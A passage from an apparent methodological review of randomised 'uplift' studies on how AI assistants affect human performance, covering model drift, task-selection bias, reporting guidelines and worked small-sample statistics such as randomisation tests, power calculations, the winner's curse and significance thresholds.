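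Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison between the groups can still be fair if an update reaches everyone at once. The study then measures the effect of a changing product over a particular period. But comparisons within the assisted group may be misleading. If experienced programmers volunteer first and beginners join after the update, a difference between versions will look like a difference between levels of experience.

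Web search and free chatbots can also change during the study, which can affect the unassisted group's results. Researchers should recruit both groups throughout the study and plot each group's results by date. A sudden change in only the assisted group's results suggests a new model version. Researchers can also send the assistant the same test questions every day and look for changes in its answers.

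Better still, researchers can use a fixed version of the model. Paskov's interviewees wanted AI companies to guarantee access to one for the whole study. An open model gives researchers more control because they can run their own copy, as Oertel and colleagues could have done with Qwen3-32B. But a fixed model may be out of date by the time the results appear, especially if the study is long, and testing a newer model means recruiting new people who haven't seen the task.

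### Choosing tasks that suit the AI

The groups may receive identical treatment and the study can still mislead if the researchers chose tasks because the AI does them well. Suppose a job consists of ten equally common tasks. An assistant saves 30 minutes on two of them and nothing on the other eight:

average saving over the whole job = (2 × 30 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 6 minutes

A trial that uses only the first two tasks finds a saving of 30 minutes, which is correct for those tasks but five times too large for the whole job. METR's second trial probably underestimated the saving, because developers held back some of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

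AI companies have a reason to choose tasks that favour AI, and the guidelines warn that their funding can influence the choice. Independent researchers can also introduce this bias while trying to design a sensitive test. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest creating obstacles that people without AI might find hard to diagnose, by limiting time, withholding materials or mislabelling samples. Such a task can show whether AI helps people overcome these obstacles, but not how often the obstacles occur.

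Researchers can also choose the assistant to suit the task. The Los Alamos team first tried a version of ChatGPT that used speech and video. Its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have, so the team switched to o1. The switch was sensible for testing what a capable assistant can do, but someone without that preliminary test might have started with the worse version.

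Researchers can check for ceiling and floor effects by first testing a few people without AI to make sure that some succeed and others fail. They should also have the AI attempt the task alone, because if it can produce a complete answer, people who just pass that answer on will all score the same. One interviewee suggested using AI agents to find badly designed tasks before recruiting people, though agents may not get stuck where beginners do.

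Even a well-chosen task can become unsuitable within months, as Anthropic found when it repeated the robot-dog project with a newer model.

To represent ordinary work, researchers can list the tasks that people in a job do and draw some at random before testing the AI on any of them. Paskov's interviewees proposed shared task libraries, which would let researchers share the work of designing good tasks. But if the tasks and solutions are public, a later model may have been trained on them, and it would then appear more helpful than it is on new work.

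### The guidelines and the interviews

Most of these threats appear in *Principles and Guidelines*, which came out of a 2026 workshop. It sets out 33 guidelines based on five principles. Four are kinds of validity, meaning reasons to trust a conclusion:

- **Construct validity:** the test measures the ability that interests the researcher.
- **Internal validity:** access to the AI caused the difference.
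- **External validity:** the result applies to other people, tasks and settings.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** the data are precise enough to support the claim.

The fifth principle is that other people should be able to see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it.

A practical template for reporting a result requires the population, the AI, the outcome, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect. The Trio quiz result would read roughly: among Python programmers, access to GPT-4o lowered scores on a quiz about a new library, taken minutes after the tasks, by 4.15 points out of 27 (95% confidence interval about 1 to 7) compared with web search alone. A result reported this way is much harder to misread than a headline about AI making programmers less competent.

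The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following them improves research. They have not yet been piloted or systematically reviewed by the research community. They cover only randomised experiments, and they say some teams will probably struggle with the workload. Adopting only some of them is also difficult because many depend on one another. For example, comparing beginners with experts requires enough participants of each kind.

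When the weakest unassisted participants drop out, the unassisted average rises, so the measured effect of AI becomes too small. The list of threats uses this example of attrition but wrongly says that it inflates the effect. Since the list has at least this one error about the direction of a bias, researchers should work out the direction for their own study instead of copying it from the list.

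Paskov's interviews show which of these problems researchers have met in practice. The team contacted 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. It grouped their difficulties into nine challenges and rated how specific each was to language models. Only one challenge, models changing during a study, got the highest rating. The middle rating went to contamination and spillover, the choice of comparison, participants' expectations and differences in AI skill. These problems also occur in other fields, but the usual remedies don't work well enough here.

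These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. The interviews can't show how common each problem is or which remedy works best. The guidelines cite the interviews and were written to address the challenges described in them, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

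### Threats in the main studies

The table applies these threats, along with attrition and carry-over, to the main results on speed, completion or test scores. Each entry is a known or plausible source of bias, but nobody has measured how large most of them were.

| Study | May make uplift look too small | May make uplift look too large | Direction unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, robot dog | Hint to unassisted team | Sudden loss of Claude; low morale | Rivalry in a shared room |
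| Wiles and colleagues, consultants | Little practice for ChatGPT newcomers | Tasks designed so GPT-4 could help | Uneven attrition |
| Shen and Tamkin, Trio speed | Syntax hints | — | AI skill not measured |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, laboratory | Help for stuck unassisted people | Expert help with prompts | — |
| Anand and Idan, exam | Discussion with peers | — | Differences in AI skill |
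| Mousavi and colleagues, security | Learning from Copilot before working alone | — | Security questions between tasks |
| Peng and colleagues, web server | — | One small task suited to Copilot | Participants' expectations |
| Becker and colleagues, first METR trial | Limited practice with AI tools | — | More than one Claude version |
| METR, second trial | Refusals and held-back tasks | — | Several agents running at once |

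## What small samples can and cannot show

A study can avoid every bias in the table above and still give the wrong answer by chance. With few participants, one or two unusually strong programmers can produce the whole gap between the groups. Readers can usually work out from the published numbers how much chance could matter. Unless the text credits a source, the calculations below are original and use published or invented figures.

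### Count what chance assigned

A randomisation test measures how easily chance alone could have produced the observed gap between groups. It assumes that the assistant makes no difference, so each participant would have got the same result in either group. It then calculates the gap for every way the random draw could have assigned participants. The p-value is the share of those assignments that give a gap at least as large as the observed one.

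Project Fetch had one team with Claude and one without, so the list of possible assignments has only two entries, one of which is what actually happened. The smallest possible one-sided p-value, which counts only gaps in Claude's favour, is therefore 1/2, however large the gap between the teams.

Anthropic's eight volunteers could be divided in 70 ways, but the list includes only the actual division and the one that swaps the two existing teams, because nobody knows how fast the other possible teams would have been.

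With k teams in each condition, the smallest one-sided p-value is:

p = 1 / C(2k, k), where C(2k, k) = (2k)! / (k!)² is the number of ways to choose k of 2k teams

A two-sided test also counts equally large gaps in the other direction, which doubles the minimum.

| Teams per condition | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 0.33 |
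| 3 | 20 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 1/70 ≈ 0.014 | 0.029 |

Four teams per condition is therefore the fewest that can give a two-sided p-value below 0.05. Public health researchers follow the same rule when they randomise whole villages or clinics, called clusters. *Randomised and non-randomised studies*, a paper on the design of such trials, calls a comparison with fewer than four clusters per condition uninformative. A robot-dog trial would need eight teams, or 32 people, to meet this minimum.

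Counting team members, sub-tasks or stretches of conversation instead of teams doesn't make up for having few teams. In *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) criticise a Thai trial that treated depressed older adults at one hospital and compared them with patients at another. Each hospital had 41 participants. That is enough to measure the difference between the two hospitals, but it doesn't show how much two hospitals differ when both offer the same care, so nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the treatment. Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues conclude that the trial can show an association but not a causal effect.

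In Project Fetch, team members shared a robot and a plan, and most sub-tasks depended on the same connection, so the results were not independent. Even if the four programming tasks common to both teams were treated as independent, they would not strengthen the evidence that Claude helped, because each team was faster at two of them.

When a trial has several teams in each condition, individual members do add information, but less than the same number of unconnected people would. *CONSORT statement*, a reporting standard for cluster trials, gives the factor by which the sample has to grow:

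design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average team size and ρ is the correlation between members of the same team. With teams of four and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 32 people in eight teams provide about as much information as 32 / 2.5 ≈ 13 people working alone. The same formula limits how much information transcripts can provide. If remarks within a team have a correlation of 0.2, even thousands of remarks from one team provide no more information than 1 / 0.2 = 5 independent remarks.

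### Nine out of ten against six out of ten

In the last pilot of the Trio study, 90% of the assisted group finished, compared with 60% of the unassisted group. The pilot had 20 people in total, so this presumably means nine out of ten against six out of ten, a difference of only three people.

Fisher's exact test applies the logic of the randomisation test to completion rates. If the assistant made no difference, the same 15 people would have finished whatever their group, and the only question is how chance divided them. There are C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways to choose the assisted group. The number that would put exactly x of the 15 finishers in it is C(15, x) × C(5, 10 − x):

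| Finishers in the assisted group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| 5 or 10 | 1.6% each |
| 6 or 9 | 13.5% each |
| 7 or 8 | 34.8% each |

The first two rows cover the splits at least as uneven as nine to six. Doubling their combined probability to count gaps in either direction gives p = 2 × (1.6% + 13.5%) ≈ 0.30, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 30% of pilots this size. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, by a standard method for small groups, runs from about 8 percentage points in favour of working without AI to 60 points in favour of the assistant.

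In a study with ten people per group, if nine assisted people finish the task, p falls below 0.05 only if three or fewer unassisted people finish. If the true completion rates were 90% with assistance and 60% without, researchers would need about 38 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Groups of five can show even less, because the number of people who finish has to differ by at least four before p drops below 0.05. In the Los Alamos laboratory study, three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first attempt (p = 0.52). In the table of individual results published by Romero-Severson and colleagues, the final count is four against three (p = 1).

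### What 26 people per group can detect

Power is the probability that a study will find a statistically significant effect if the effect has a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups of n people, the smallest true effect that a study will detect with that probability is roughly:

d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance at 0.05, and 0.84, the extra margin that gives 80% power. For the main Trio study, with 26 people per group:

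d = 2.8 × √(2/26) ≈ 0.78

| People per group | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | d ≈ 1.3 |
| 26 | d ≈ 0.78 |
| 50 | d ≈ 0.56 |
| 100 | d ≈ 0.40 |
| 175 | d ≈ 0.30 |

(For very small groups the formula is slightly too optimistic, and the first row corrects for this.)

Shen and Tamkin chose their sample to detect an effect size of 0.85 on the quiz, and 26 people per group is enough for that. Completion times varied by about 8 minutes from person to person, so the same sample could reliably detect only a speed gain of about 6.5 minutes or more, on tasks that took the unassisted group about 25 minutes. If the assistant really saved 2 minutes, which was the average difference in the study, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in seven.

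*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to plan for an effect size (d) of 0.3 to 0.4 when they have no better estimate. Detecting an effect of that size requires roughly 100 to 175 people per group, even at the conventional significance threshold.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no speed-up"

Shen and Tamkin plot confidence intervals for their main results but don't print the limits. Readers can reconstruct them from the p-values and group sizes.

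The speed result had a p-value of 0.391. With 52 people, this corresponds to a t-statistic of about 0.87, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. Then:

d = 0.87 × √(2/26) ≈ 0.24

standard error of d ≈ √[2/26 + d²/(2 × 52)] ≈ 0.28

95% interval = 0.24 ± 1.96 × 0.28, or about −0.3 to 0.8

The quiz effect was 0.738, with the unassisted group ahead:

standard error ≈ √[2/26 + 0.738²/104] ≈ 0.29

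95% interval = 0.738 ± 1.96 × 0.29, or about 0.2 to 1.3

The two intervals are almost equally wide and overlap a great deal. The results are compatible with a speed gain of 0.7 and a learning loss of 0.3, which would be much more favorable to the assistant than the headline result. They are also compatible with no speed gain and a very large learning loss. The data show that there is probably a learning loss, but they can't show that it is larger than the speed gain.

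A claim of "no effect" on speed has to meet the same standard as the claim that BCG's consultants matched the data scientists. Researchers who treat an effect size (d) below 0.2 as negligible would need at least about 190 people per group to support it. Very few trials with non-experts are close to that size.

### Why pilots exaggerate

With ten people per group, a difference reaches p < 0.05 only if the observed d is at least 0.94. If the true effect is 0.5, most pilots of that size will miss it, and the estimates from those that detect it will be almost double the true effect or more, averaging about 1.2.

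Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse, and Colquhoun (2014) uses simulations to measure it in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*. It does harm because researchers tend to publish the pilots that worked or build their next study around them. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, when social and behavioural scientists repeat a study with new participants, the effect is typically less than half the original size.

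The last Trio pilot found effect sizes (d) of 1.11 for speed and 1.7 for the quiz. If it had ten people per group, the 95% intervals were about 0.2 to 2.1 and 0.7 to 2.7. The main study's estimates, 0.24 and 0.74, fall just inside the lower ends, so the two studies don't contradict each other. The pilot's intervals were wide enough that a careful reader would not have expected effects above 1 again.

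### Many outcomes and very small subgroups

If an assistant has no effect on anything and researchers test m independent outcomes at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is:

1 − 0.95ᵐ

If a study tests five independent outcomes at the 5% significance level and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. With ten outcomes, it is 40%. The outcomes in a real study usually overlap, which lowers the chance somewhat. Multiple comparisons can mislead honest researchers too. *Impact of redefining statistical significance on P-hacking and false positive rates* cites Gelman and Loken's point that a data set can offer many comparisons without anyone deliberately fishing for a good one.

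The Trio study shows how quickly comparisons accumulate. Shen and Tamkin compared time, total quiz score and scores on five parts of the quiz. They also asked participants to rate their learning, their enjoyment and the difficulty of each stage, and tested four correlations among assisted participants. Those who used more of their questions for debugging tended to take longer (r = 0.43, p = 0.033) and score lower on the quiz (r = −0.41, p = 0.043), while the total number of questions had no clear relationship with either outcome.

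The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Correcting for these four tests raises the p-values for the two debugging results to 0.13 and 0.17. The main quiz result holds up much better, since doubling its p-value to account for two main outcomes gives 0.02.

Subgroups have a more basic problem. Quiz scores in the study varied by about 21 percentage points between people in the same group. If scores vary as much among people who use the assistant in the same way, the margin of error for a subgroup's average is:

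two people: ±1.96 × 21 / √2 ≈ 29 points

seven people: ±1.96 × 21 / √7 ≈ 16 points

The two people who generated code and then asked about it averaged 86%. The true average for people who work this way could easily be 60%, which is below the unassisted group's average.

Comparing the gains of two subgroups takes far more people than measuring the overall gain. Suppose half the participants are beginners and half are experts. Each subgroup's gain is estimated from half the data, so its variance is twice that of the overall gain. Subtracting one gain from the other adds their variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall gain. If the difference between subgroups is as large as the overall gain, researchers need four times as many people to detect it. *Principles and Guidelines* gives the same figure. If the difference is half as large, they need sixteen times as many.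 This is why even Cui's trial of thousands of developers couldn't establish that junior staff gained more.

### A stricter threshold or an interval

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. The idea comes from a proposal by 72 researchers, and its logic is easiest to see with round numbers. Imagine 1,000 studies, of which 100 test an effect that exists. With 80% power and a threshold of 0.05:

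real effects detected: 100 × 0.80 = 80

false alarms: 900 × 0.05 = 45

share of significant results that are false: 45 / 125 = 36%

At a significance threshold of 0.005, with samples large enough to keep 80% power, the number of false alarms drops to 4.5, or about 5% of significant results. If the threshold is 0.05 and the studies have 14% power, as the Trio study had for a 2-minute saving, the share rises to 76%.

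These figures depend heavily on the assumption that only one in ten of the tested effects exists. If half of them did, only about 6% of significant results would be false at 0.05 with good power. But that 6% is an average that includes very strong results, and a result just under the 0.05 threshold is more likely to be false. *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* calculates that a p-value of 0.043 carries a false positive risk of at least 23%, even if the effect had a 50% chance of existing before the test.

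The main objection to the 0.005 threshold is that it requires larger samples. *Statistical significance*, an article on medical imaging research, reports that keeping 80% power at this threshold takes 70% more participants. When Leung, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of lowering the study design significance threshold to 0.005*, applied the threshold to the designs of 125 cancer trials, the median increase in sample size was 111%, with 2.65 more years of recruitment. Most AI models would be obsolete by then. If a team keeps its original sample, it loses power. With 26 people per group and a true effect the size of the Trio quiz result, power falls from about 75% at 0.05 to about 40% at 0.005. *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence* makes the more general criticism that a single fixed threshold does not account for this trade-off between false alarms and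 missed effects.

The threshold can also favour the less reliable study. The Trio pilot's quiz result (p = 0.003) would pass, while the main study's result (p = 0.010) would count only as suggestive, even though the main study had more than twice as many people, a better design and a far more believable estimate. A lower threshold reduces false alarms but makes the winner's curse worse, because an estimate has to be larger to pass.

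The case for reporting intervals is stronger. A manager can see from an interval of 0.2 to 1.3, but not from "p = 0.010", that the learning loss is probably real and could be anything from slight to severe. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because *Principles and Guidelines* also asks for intervals and prefers labels such as "suggestive" and "strong" to "significant". The threshold is most useful for discouraging researchers from announcing a surprising discovery based on a single p-value of 0.04. But an interval accounts only for chance, and the true effect can be well outside it if there was contamination or the task was badly chosen.

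### More precision without many more people

**Measure ability beforehand.** Much of the variation in scores comes from differences in skill that existed before the study. If a pre-test has a correlation r with the final score, adjusting for it leaves 1 − r² of the variance. With r = 0.7:

1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so 26 people per group are as informative as 26 / 0.51 ≈ 51

Adjusting for a pre-test makes a result more precise only if the pre-test predicts the outcome. Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how long people took to draw a border of asterisks around some text. The p-value for the quiz rose from 0.010 to 0.016, so the adjustment didn't make the result more precise. A short test of asynchronous programming would probably have predicted quiz scores better. Researchers should give the pre-test before assigning people to groups, so that the assignment can't affect it.

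In the Trio study, nine people got full marks on the initial check of asynchronous concepts, and six of them were in the unassisted group. Simple random assignment gives a split at least that uneven nearly half the time. Stratifying the assignment by score would have made the split five to four.

The analysis should also take the strata into account. *What's Old Is New* (2026), a study of small-group tutorials, does this with a randomisation test that shuffles people only among others with the same pre-test score. The test used a million random shuffles instead of every possible one.

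In tiny studies, very fine strata raise the smallest p-value a study can reach, because they leave fewer possible assignments. Eight teams sorted into four matched pairs can be assigned in only 2⁴ = 16 ways, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, compared with 0.029 without pairing. With six pairs, it is 2/64 ≈ 0.03.

**Give each person several tasks.** A single task measures ability poorly, because someone may happen to know the answer or misread the instructions. If a person's scores on different tasks have a correlation of ρ, averaging k tasks reduces the variance to this share of its original value:

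ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

With ρ = 0.5 and four tasks, the share is 0.625, so 26 people doing four tasks each give about as much information as 42 people doing one task each. An analysis that treated the 26 × 4 = 104 scores as independent would make the interval much too narrow. Researchers avoid this by averaging each person's scores or by using a mixed-effects model, which has a separate term for each person's general ability.

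Tasks provide more statistical information when a study randomizes access to AI separately for each one, as METR's first trial did. The analysis still has to allow for some developers gaining more from AI than others.

**Preregistering the analysis** stops researchers from trying several analyses and choosing whichever one gives the result they want, though it doesn't narrow the interval. Before running the main study, Shen and Tamkin registered how they would grade the quiz and when they would disqualify a participant. Of the 53 people who completed every part, they excluded one, who had left four questions blank. With groups of 26, a couple of exclusions chosen after seeing the scores could have moved a p-value across 0.05.

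### What a small study is still good for

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of what each person did. But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them rather than abandon tests, and a detailed record can't show that ChatGPT caused the difference between two groups of five. Their record is still more useful than their completion rates. Of the six people who failed on the first attempt, five failed on the second day, when they had to pick a bacterial colony, grow it to the right density and trigger production of the protein. Designers of a larger trial can use this to decide where to look for uplift.

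They also offer a rule of thumb for sample size. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should have about 100 people, so that the study can catch successes that happen 1% of the time. This is too few to be confident of seeing even one:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Reaching a 95% chance takes about 300 people. The same arithmetic limits what a researcher can conclude from seeing no successes. If nobody in a group of five completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

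One success is enough to show that something is possible. Project Fetch showed, without needing a significance test, that four people with no robotics training could connect to an unfamiliar robot and program it within a day. Small studies are also a cheap way to find faults in a design, such as the cheating in the first Trio pilots. They can detect very large effects too. If all five assisted people finish and none of five unassisted people do, p is 0.008.

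Researchers can get a precise estimate by pooling several small trials if they use the same task in each and publish the averages, spreads and group sizes. Ten trials the size of the Trio study, pooled, could detect a d of about 0.78 / √10 ≈ 0.25. The main difficulty is running all ten before the assistant changes.
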